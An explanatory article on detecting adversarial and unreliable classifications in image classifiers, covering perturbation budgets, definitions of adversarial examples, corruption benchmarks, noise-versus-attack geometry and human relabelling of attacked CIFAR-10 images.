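# Detecting adversarial inputs and detecting unreliable classifications in image classifiers

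## What is the difference between a perturbed image and an unreliable classification?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings engineers adjust using pictures with known labels. A classifier can make ordinary mistakes because the cat is half hidden or the network learned the category badly. An attacker can also cause a mistake by altering the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice.

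One protection is a detector, a second program that checks each image and can hold back the label. Its designers first have to decide whether to build an attack detector, which flags images that someone has altered, or a reliability detector, which flags labels that are probably wrong, whatever the cause. The two give the same result on many images, but they differ when the classifier labels an altered image correctly or an unaltered image incorrectly.

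### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, measures 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into one score per label. The scores are called logits and can be any size, including negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

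$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. That probability, the maximum softmax probability, often serves as a confidence score.

Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) works through a picture of a cat with three possible labels. The logit for "cat" is 3.2, and the other two are 5.1 and −1.7. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which normalize to probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The classifier therefore gives a wrong label with a confidence score of 87%, although nobody has altered the picture. Engineers measure the size of such an error with a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, −log 0.13, or 2.04. A loss near zero would mean that the classifier had assigned nearly all the probability to "cat".

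A confidence of 87% means an 87% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

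### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is any change to an image, whether it comes from a dusty lens or from an attacker. To study attacks, researchers cap the size of the change, and for that they need a norm, a rule that boils a change down to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the L0 norm counts how many pixels changed at all. The cap is the perturbation budget, written ε. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each value may move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once. (The fraction appears because programs usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.)

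The budget limits the size of a change so that the picture should still show the same thing, but size is a crude proxy for meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made two changes of the same L2 size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added random noise that a viewer cannot see.

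The standard way to search for a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only the gradient of the loss. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the update $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$. Each update moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss L, and then Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

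### Rejection, and how to score a detector

When a detector flags a case, the system can reject it, which means returning no label and handing the case to a fallback. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic network that passes a doubtful scan to a doctor, and a car that relies on its other sensors for braking when the camera network's prediction is uncertain. Systems usually decide whether to reject by comparing a score with a threshold. In *GAT* (2019), a paper on detecting attacks and classifying in spite of them, the system computes a score for each image and its predicted label, rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold T, and otherwise returns the label.

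A false positive is a flag on a case that should have passed, and a false negative is a failure to flag a case that should have been caught. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher detector score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the maximum softmax probability to separate right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC was high even though the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, because it depends only on the ranking, and most of the right answers scored higher still.

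The positives for an attack detector are attacked images, while the positives for a reliability detector are images the classifier gets wrong. If a detector flags an attacked image that the classifier got right, the flag is therefore a true positive for attack detection but a false positive for reliability detection.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" has no agreed meaning. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, state that no precise definition exists. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use into three. Here x is the original image, x′ is the perturbed image, h gives the classifier's label and c gives the true label. All three definitions compare h(x′), the classifier's label for the perturbed image, with another label,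 but they differ in which one.

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The label is different from the one before the perturbation.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The label is not the true label of the original.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The label is not the true label of the perturbed image itself.

The three coincide if the classifier was right about the original image and the perturbation does not change the true label. Much of the literature assumes both conditions, which is reasonable for faint noise on a clear photograph.

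Tramèr and colleagues built images that break the second condition. In one case, they changed 20 pixels of a "3" from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that it became a "5". Models trained to ignore small changes still output "3". This is not an error under the first definition, because the output did not change. The output is correct under the second definition, because the original was a "3", but wrong under the third, because people now see a "5".

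Other combinations split the definitions differently:

| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat with faint noise; output goes from "cat" to "dog" | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial |
| A "3" redrawn as a "5"; output stays "3" | no | no | adversarial |
| A "3" redrawn as a "5"; output becomes "5" | adversarial | adversarial | no |
| An image already misclassified; faint noise makes the output correct | adversarial | no | no |
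| An image already misclassified; faint noise changes nothing | no | adversarial | adversarial |

*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) studies the case in the fourth row by examining how often misclassified photographs are classified correctly after an imperceptible change.

The choice of definition can greatly change a measured result. One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a sound mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test images, no change within an L∞ budget of 0.4 (102/255, which is very large) could shift the output from the original image's correct label, c(x). The proof did not cover whether the output matched the label people would give the altered image. On 100 images that the researchers altered within that budget, the model's output matched the original label 96% of the time, which is the agreement relevant to the second definition, but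 matched the label people gave the altered image only about 60% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the output matched people's labels 12% of the time.

Diochnos and colleagues derive the same gap in a toy problem where the inputs are strings of bits. The true label is 1 if every bit in some fixed group is 1, and the classifier applies the same rule to a group it has learned. If the true group has 4 bits and the learned group has 100, their formulas imply that an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's output, which makes it look very robust. But at most 5 flips are enough to make it wrong. The attacker can set the 4 bits in the true group to 1, which makes the true label 1, and the output almost always stays 0 because dozens of the other bits in the learned group are still 0.

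They recommend the error-region definition, which seems to be the only suitable one for anyone who has to act on the output. A classifier that gives every image the same label passes the first test because its prediction never changes, yet it is useless. A flawless classifier can fail the first two tests because it correctly changes its answer when a "3" becomes a "5". However, true labels for perturbed images are usually unavailable, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, so they adopt the corrupted-instance definition instead. Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 human evaluators to label their images. Automating this step is risky. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) went back to human labels because the algorithm from earlier work did not assign labels correctly. Some altered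 images also have no correct label, and none of the three tests handles these well.

### Two separate questions about one image

For any image that reaches a classifier, we can ask whether someone perturbed it and whether the label is right for what the image now shows. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four possible cases.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier receives 1,000 images, 100 of which an attacker has perturbed. It misclassifies 60 of the perturbed images and 45 of the 900 unperturbed ones.

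| | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Perturbed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

A perfect attack detector for this classifier would flag all 100 perturbed images and no others. It would stop 60 errors but also discard 40 correct answers, though whether that matters depends on the use. The 45 errors on unperturbed images would remain, so one in twenty of the labels the system returned would be wrong.

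A perfect reliability detector flags the 105 errors instead. The system then returns all 895 correct labels and no incorrect ones. However, the operator does not learn about the 40 failed attacks and cannot distinguish the 60 successful attacks from the 45 ordinary mistakes using the flags alone.

Each detector is mediocre at the other's task. With ties counted as half, the attack detector's yes-or-no flag has an AUROC of 0.76 for finding errors, and the reliability detector's flag has an AUROC of 0.78 for finding attacks. Both detectors are perfect at their own tasks, so better engineering will not remove this difference in performance.

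*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) describes an attack detector based on statistical traces in the pixels of perturbed images. In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) built a reliability detector that flips or slightly shifts the image and checks whether the classification changes. It is meant to catch both ordinary errors and errors caused by attacks.

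Scoring can hide this difference. *GAT* measures the share of clean images that the system classifies correctly and does not reject, and the share of perturbed images that it misclassifies and does not reject. A rejected perturbed image therefore counts as properly handled even if the classifier had it right. In the invented example, the attack detector and the reliability detector both score 855 out of 900 on clean images, with no errors on perturbed ones. These scores don't show that the attack detector accepts 45 misclassified clean images and rejects 40 correctly classified perturbed ones.

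Smith and Gal avoided part of this problem by evaluating their detectors twice on photographs of cats and dogs. The negatives were clean images and images with random noise, so a detector that flagged mere noise scored lower. The positives were all the attacked images in the first evaluation, and only those whose label the attack had changed in the second. The two results were close for the stronger attacks, because about nine in ten attempts succeeded. The weakest attack took one step and changed the label only 56% of the time. Against it, their best detection score had an AUROC of 0.557 on all the attacked images and 0.497 on the successful ones, so its slight advantage over chance came from attacks that had not changed the label.

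## Is there a boundary between clean, corrupted and adversarial images?

An attack detector has to sort images into perturbed and unperturbed ones. But a perturbation can be any size from zero upwards, and many harmful ones are corruptions, such as sensor noise, blur and compression, that aren't intended to fool the classifier. If there is no sharp boundary between clean, corrupted and adversarial images, a detector's designers have to choose where to draw the line.

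### One image under a growing perturbation

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation to a photograph of a bird and slowly increases the perturbation's size. At first the classifier's label stays the same. Then the label changes while the photograph still looks untouched. At a larger size, a viewer notices an odd texture, and at a much larger size nobody can make out the bird.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, collected evidence on the middle two stages. They ran AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, on classifiers at several L∞ budgets and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on this share, because it may miss a harmful perturbation. They also asked 330 people recruited online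 to say whether bird photographs were perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs, each in a clean version and at four budgets, for a total of 50 images.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary network, birds | Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | People viewing the birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 91.7% | 83.9% | |
| 1/255 | 0.15% | 39.2% | 80.1% | almost always miss it |
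| 2/255 | 0.00% | 6.5% | 76.0% | do poorly |
| 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.04% | 66.3% | a majority notice |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.5% | over 80% notice |

For the ordinary bird classifier, nearly every label changes within a single step on the 0–255 scale, well before people notice anything. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an attack at 1/255 changes the labels of more than half of the correctly classified images but not the rest, so images differ in how much perturbation it takes to change their labels. The third network was trained adversarially, which means that engineers attacked the training images anew at each training step and trained the network on the results. It still classifies 45.5% of images correctly at 8/255, so for many images the change would probably become visible before the label changed. This comparison is rough because people judged larger photographs than those in CIFAR-10.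 They also knew that some images were perturbed and had seen examples, so people who weren't looking for perturbations would presumably notice fewer.

The order of the two thresholds can also change with the direction of the perturbation. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show an aeroplane that their network classified correctly under random noise so strong that a person can hardly make it out. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, set the strength of their test corruptions between the two thresholds. The lower limit was the intensity at which an ordinary network's accuracy began to fall, and the upper limit was the intensity at which the change became visually disturbing to people.

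How much distortion makes an object unrecognisable depends on the observer. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as by rebuilding them from small tiles of other pictures. They tuned five intensity levels so that at the highest, either people or a standard vision network did no better than chance. Nineteen people viewed images for 2.5 seconds each and picked one of 16 categories. The best models matched or outperformed the best of these people.

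A system that can reject images has one more threshold, the minimum confidence at which it accepts a label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that accuracy doesn't show when confidence falls below this threshold. If the minimum is 0.8 and a corruption lowers the confidence of a correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same but the system now rejects the image. Accuracy also doesn't show how many labels changed, because images that become wrong are offset by images that become right. Evaluators can see either effect only by comparing the results for each image with those for its perturbed version.

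Images that are vulnerable to one corruption also tend to be vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly when clean, applied digital corruptions, and ranked the images by the average probability the classifier still gave to the true label. They then used a camera to recapture the same images from a screen or a print. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. Ranking by confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and random selection would find about 20%. Swapping scores between images of the same class made the predictions worse, so the scores capture something about the individual image. Still, more than half of the print failures fell outside the riskiest 20%.

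### From errors in noise to errors nearby

These results place the thresholds on a common path but do not explain why the label can change so early on it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors in random noise have the same source. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and the images that a classifier gets wrong fill some region of that space. The edge of this region is part of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top label changes. Testing a classifier with noise measures what fraction of the noisy images land in the region, while attacking it measures the distance from the original image to the nearest point in the region.

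If the boundary is flat, one measurement determines the other. Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose the boundary is a flat wall at distance d from a clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the image across, since movement along the wall makes no difference. Gaussian noise behaves the same way in every direction, so that part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation s, and an error occurs when it exceeds d. If m is the error rate and Φ is the normal distribution function (the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below a given value), then

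$$m = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

Suppose s = 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the error rate is 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the decision boundary is at a distance of about 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23.

The noise is far longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of n squared numbers that average s² each, so its length is close to s√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes the length about 39. If 1% of noise vectors of that length cause an error, there must be an error about 170 times closer to the clean image, at a distance of about 0.23. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by about 0.15 of a step, which nobody would notice.

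The gap comes from the number of dimensions. The same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17 in an image with three pixel values, which is less than the distance to the boundary, but its typical length is 5.54 in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Ford and colleagues conclude that explaining adversarial examples doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary, because a flat one would put errors about as close as attacks find them.

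The formula also shows why it is hard to prevent attacks by reducing errors on noisy images. To move the boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 at the same noise level, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

### Where the flat boundary fits and where it fails

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of an image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most of the results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

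The error rate for one wrong label can give a good estimate of the distance to that error but miss a much closer error with a different label. For example, when noise with s = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the output changed to "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the researchers let the attack aim for any wrong label, it found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024.

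Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. It implies that if Gaussian noise with standard deviation s causes errors at a rate m below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy of the image to the nearest error is at most −sΦ⁻¹(m). A flat boundary gives this maximum distance. With s = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier. But these copies already look grainy, and the inequality does not guarantee an error near the clean photograph. The argument that there is one still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

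The assumption fails badly for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks. The network withstands small perturbations but classifies noisy images less accurately than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise at s = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which blots out scattered pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either dark or light. Thresholding removes small changes even when they affect every pixel, but it does not help when noise changes some pixels completely.

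### Corruption benchmarks

If adversarial and noise errors have one source, training against either should help against both. Ford and colleagues tested this with a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The version for ImageNet is called ImageNet-C and the one for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10-C. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the severities:

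| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| With Gaussian noise, s = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped greatly with noise and glass blur, which supports the argument. Training with noise also made the networks somewhat harder to attack. But both methods worsened performance on fog and contrast, and training with stronger noise (s = 0.4) lowered the overall average to 74.7%. The flat-boundary formula does not apply to fog because it assumes the change spreads evenly over all directions, whereas fog shifts the whole picture in a consistent way.

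Laugros and colleagues studied a wider set of corruptions, including rotations, translations and objects blocking the view, and drew the stronger conclusion that robustness to attacks and robustness to common corruptions are independent. They found that training on one kind of noise protected a network against other kinds, and the same was true of blur, but they saw no such overlap between other corruptions. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Ford and colleagues found large gains on some corruptions and large losses on others, and a different mix of corruptions could bring the average close to zero.

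JPEG compression in the ImageNet-C benchmark also caused many errors, although its effect was barely visible and nobody intended it to fool a network. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy images. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the strongest Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% of the published files, which were compressed after the same noise was added. In one example, the label changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%. These images were already very noisy, and the isoperimetric inequality implies that such images lie close to errors.

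ImageNet-C has since become a weaker test. Li and colleagues note that modern networks learn from huge collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and compression, so a good score may only mean that a network has seen the corruptions before. They therefore made artificial distortions for LAION-C. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that classifiers were clearly worse than people on noisy images, but *LAION-C* found that the best models matched or beat the best people even on its unfamiliar distortions.

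Resistance to attacks has not kept pace. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) reports that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, has levelled off. This may still be consistent with a common source, because the flat-boundary formula predicts something similar. A network can match people on a benchmark with an error rate of a few per cent or more, but it needs a vastly lower rate to move the nearest error out of an attacker's reach.

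### Is a norm the right ruler?

So far, the size of a perturbation has meant its norm, but changes of equal norm can affect an image very differently, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple. Muthukumar and colleagues call a perturbation safe if the true label stays the same and unsafe if it changes. In their example, Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation leave a rose hip recognisable, while a fourth change turns it into something else. All four changes have the same L∞ size, so no L∞ limit can allow the first three and exclude the fourth.

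They propose to measure instead how far a perturbation moves the image towards pictures of other classes. For a photograph x, they take 50 training images from each other class and treat the straight line from x to each of them as an unsafe direction u. The score of a perturbation δ, which they call projected displacement, is

$$\max_u \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)},$$

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ covers along u, and g(x, u) is half the distance from x to the training image in that direction. A score of 1 means that the perturbation has taken the picture halfway to an image of another class.

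Suppose the relevant training image is at distance 60, so that g is 30. The Gaussian noise from the earlier calculation has length 39, but it moves the photograph only about 0.1 in any particular direction, so it scores close to zero. A change of the same length straight towards the training image scores 1.3. The measure is anisotropic, meaning that it depends on the direction of a change as well as its length. It is also local, because the same change can be safe for one photograph and unsafe for another.

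The researchers tested projected displacement on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 150 corruptions (30 types at five severities). They counted the corruptions as safe and used the differences between photographs of different classes as unsafe perturbations. Many corruptions were as large in L∞ as the unsafe perturbations, so any L∞ budget that excluded the unsafe perturbations also excluded many corruptions. Projected displacement separated most of the corruptions from the unsafe perturbations. DreamSim, a neural network tuned on people's judgements of similarity, did too, but projected displacement needs no such network. The worst weather effects scored high on both measures, which seems right because they remove most of what a viewer would need to recognise the image.

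However, replacing one photograph with another is an unsafe change that is easy to recognise. The test provides less evidence about subtle edits, such as redrawing a "3" as a "5", for which researchers have had to ask people for labels. The measure also needs the original image and its label, so nobody can use it directly to detect problems in an incoming picture. A low score also doesn't show that the classifier is right. In the example above, an adversarial perturbation of length 0.23 would score below 0.01 because the picture has hardly changed, yet the classifier's label would be wrong. A norm has faults, but it does measure how close the classifier is to failing. Both measures are needed to describe the path from clean to unrecognisable images, because the classifier can fail long before the picture's meaning changes.

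### Does searching for an error make it different in kind?

The main reply to the continuum argument is that an attacker computes a harmful perturbation rather than relying on chance to produce one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown in theory that resistance to random noise is clearly distinct from resistance to attacks.

Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial and random perturbations on two standard ImageNet networks. Their attack succeeded on 94% of images for one network and 97% for the other. For these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's length. At least one random perturbation changed the label for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images, respectively. Testing a classifier with random noise of this size would therefore make it look almost perfectly stable. They describe such a classifier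 as probabilistically stable but deterministically unstable.

This result is compatible with the argument of Ford and colleagues, whose noise was about 170 times as long as the distance to the boundary. By the same formula, if noise is only ten times as long as that distance in an image with 150,528 values, a flat boundary is 39 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is below 10^-300. Ford and colleagues infer from the errors under large noise that a small attack exists, while Sutton and colleagues start from a small attack and show that moderate noise does not cause errors. Noise and attacks differ less in their effects when there are fewer dimensions. In two-category problems made from CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the attack changed the label of about 41% of the attackable images at least once in 2,000 tries. Even with this few dimensions, a flat boundary at the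 attack's distance would produce almost no errors, so either the attack missed closer errors or the boundary curves.

The two papers differ on whether training with noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large drop in accuracy. Each paper either found adversarial training more effective or recommends it for this purpose.

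Attackers can have more or less freedom to search for a harmful perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies a semi-random case in which the attacker searches freely within a randomly chosen set of directions. If the decision boundary is flat, an attacker who controls k out of n independent directions needs a perturbation √(n/k) times as long as the shortest possible one. In the 224 by 224 example, control of 1% of the directions raises the length from 0.23 to 2.3, or about 1.5 steps per pixel value if spread evenly, which people would mostly miss. An attacker restricted to a single random line typically needs a length of about 90, or 59 steps per value, which everyone would notice. Varying the number of directions covers the full range from random noise to the worst case, and only a little freedom to search is enough to make the harmful change hard to see.

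The direction a search finds depends on how the network stores information. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks to networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers. Concepts in such a network have to overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Ordinary images activate few concepts at a time, which keeps this interference small, but an attacker can combine many small changes that all push towards the same wrong label.

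Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack exactly in small artificial networks. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it, where 1 means the same direction, while random perturbations averaged 0.00. As the networks' internal layouts became more alike, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. This is good evidence that successful attacks have a structure that random noise lacks. But the best attack in these networks points straight at the boundary between two labels, as it does in the flat-boundary argument, and the interference helps to explain where that boundary lies.

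The continuum claim therefore holds for where errors lie. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the space around an image, and some slices showed an error from PGD and an error from random noise in the same connected region. The PGD error differed only in being closer to the clean image. The scaling path also has no break at which an image becomes adversarial. One response is to make the penalty for rejecting an image depend on the size of its perturbation.

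The case for a continuum between clean, corrupted and adversarial images is much weaker in practice. A classifier's accuracy on fog or blur does not predict its accuracy under attack, and passing a test with moderate noise is almost no evidence of robustness to attack. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation would almost never push an image across the decision boundary. A misclassified image that close to a correctly classified photograph is therefore strong evidence that someone searched for the change, or at least that the change has some structure, as with JPEG compression. A detector cannot use this evidence, however, because it receives only the perturbed image and cannot measure its distance from the original.

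## When does an image have no correct label?

Scoring a perturbed image against the original's label is valid only if the image still shows the same thing. A large enough change can make it show something else or nothing recognisable, and some images show none of the classifier's classes even before they are perturbed.

There are three common standards for the right label. The original label is the one the dataset gave before any change. The human majority is the label most people give to the image as it now looks. The third standard is an ideal classifier (the Bayes classifier), which would know how often each label goes with exactly these pixels and return the most frequent one. All three agree on a clear photograph with faint noise, but they can fail or conflict on five kinds of image:

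| What the image shows | Is any label right? | Who can decide? | Is a wrong label the classifier's fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or a pattern with no object | No | People who may answer "nothing" | Only if it could have rejected the image |
| An object outside the label set | None on the list | People, or the image's source | Only if it could have rejected the image |
| An object degraded beyond recognition | The original label is true, but the image no longer justifies it | People, or an ideal classifier if the pixels hold traces that people miss | No, unless it reports high confidence |
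| Something that fits two labels | Both are defensible | An ideal classifier, which would know the odds | No, unless it reports high confidence |
| A different class from the original | Yes, the new one | People looking at the changed image | Yes, if it returns the old label |

Strictly, an image is unclassifiable only if nothing in it justifies any of the classifier's labels. Examples are television static, a horse shown to a classifier with labels only for cats and dogs, and a bird hidden by heavy noise. An image that fits two labels is ambiguous rather than unclassifiable. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If such photographs show cats 70% of the time, the best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong for the other 30%. A "3" redrawn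 as a "5" has a correct label, "5", but its recorded label is still "3".

A network can sometimes classify a degraded image better than people can, because the pixels can still hold enough information to identify the object, as with the noisy aeroplane image from Sutton and colleagues.

### People looking at attacked images

Attacks on CIFAR-10 normally use an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the benchmark rests on the assumption that no change of this size alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They adversarially trained a network on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and ran AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images. The network misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images, which gave it a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time.

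Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images and their clean versions. They did this on a web page, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image, they picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. The people's average was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. They must therefore have got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong too, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

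The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They then divided the invalid images into two groups:

- **Deceptive** images made up 39% of the invalid ones, or about 284. The network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong label. The perturbations had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked, and one horse, for example, had come to look like a dog.
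- **Ambiguous** images were the other 443 or so. They showed no clear object.

No label is justifiable for an ambiguous image, whereas a deceptive image has a justifiable label and the network returned it. The network's answer for the deceptive image was therefore arguably correct under the error-region definition.

The study was small, and its raters had a stake in the result. They knew the images were perturbed, and they had to choose one of the ten labels even when they recognized nothing.

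### How much does the correction change?

Bartoldson and colleagues propose to drop invalid images from the benchmark. Their corrected score keeps the same number of successes and divides by a smaller total:

$$\frac{7371}{10000} = 73.71\% \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \frac{7371}{10000-727} = \frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

The number of successes stays the same because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors. But an attacked image can be invalid even if the output still matches the original label, as with the redrawn "3" that robust MNIST models went on labelling "3". If k of the 7,371 successes are also invalid, the score becomes (7371 − k)/(9273 − k). With 5% of them invalid, it is 78.6%. If invalid images were as common among the successes as among the errors, it would fall back to 73.7%. That is unlikely, since a change that destroys the object will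 usually change the output too, but ignoring invalid successes probably makes the 79.5% score somewhat too high.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate people's score by assuming that people would label all 7,371 of the network's successes correctly, then adding the average number of the remaining images that people got right. The estimate is 90.46% on all images and 96.46% on the valid ones. Dropping the invalid images raises both the network's score and people's score by about six points, so the network stays about 17 points behind. The correction mainly changes the comparison with a perfect score, which is not attainable on the original benchmark.

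The paper describes roughly 10% of attacked images as invalid, which is close to the raters' average error of 9.5%, but the 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. The figures differ because an image that one rater got wrong still counted as valid if enough of the others got it right.

The researchers had a second reason to expect a ceiling. They trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss on attacked images:

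$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches E. With synthetic training images of perfect quality, E is 0.48, which the researchers convert to an accuracy of about 90%. This roughly matches the human estimate, but another formula they fitted has an E of 0.52, which converts to about 87%.

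### Why overlapping labels cap robust accuracy

Even an ideal classifier makes mistakes if the same image can carry different labels. Its error rate is the Bayes error,

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right],$$

where p(k | x) is the probability that image x has label k. For the photographs that are cats 70% of the time, the term in brackets is 0.3. The Bayes error is the average of this term over all images.

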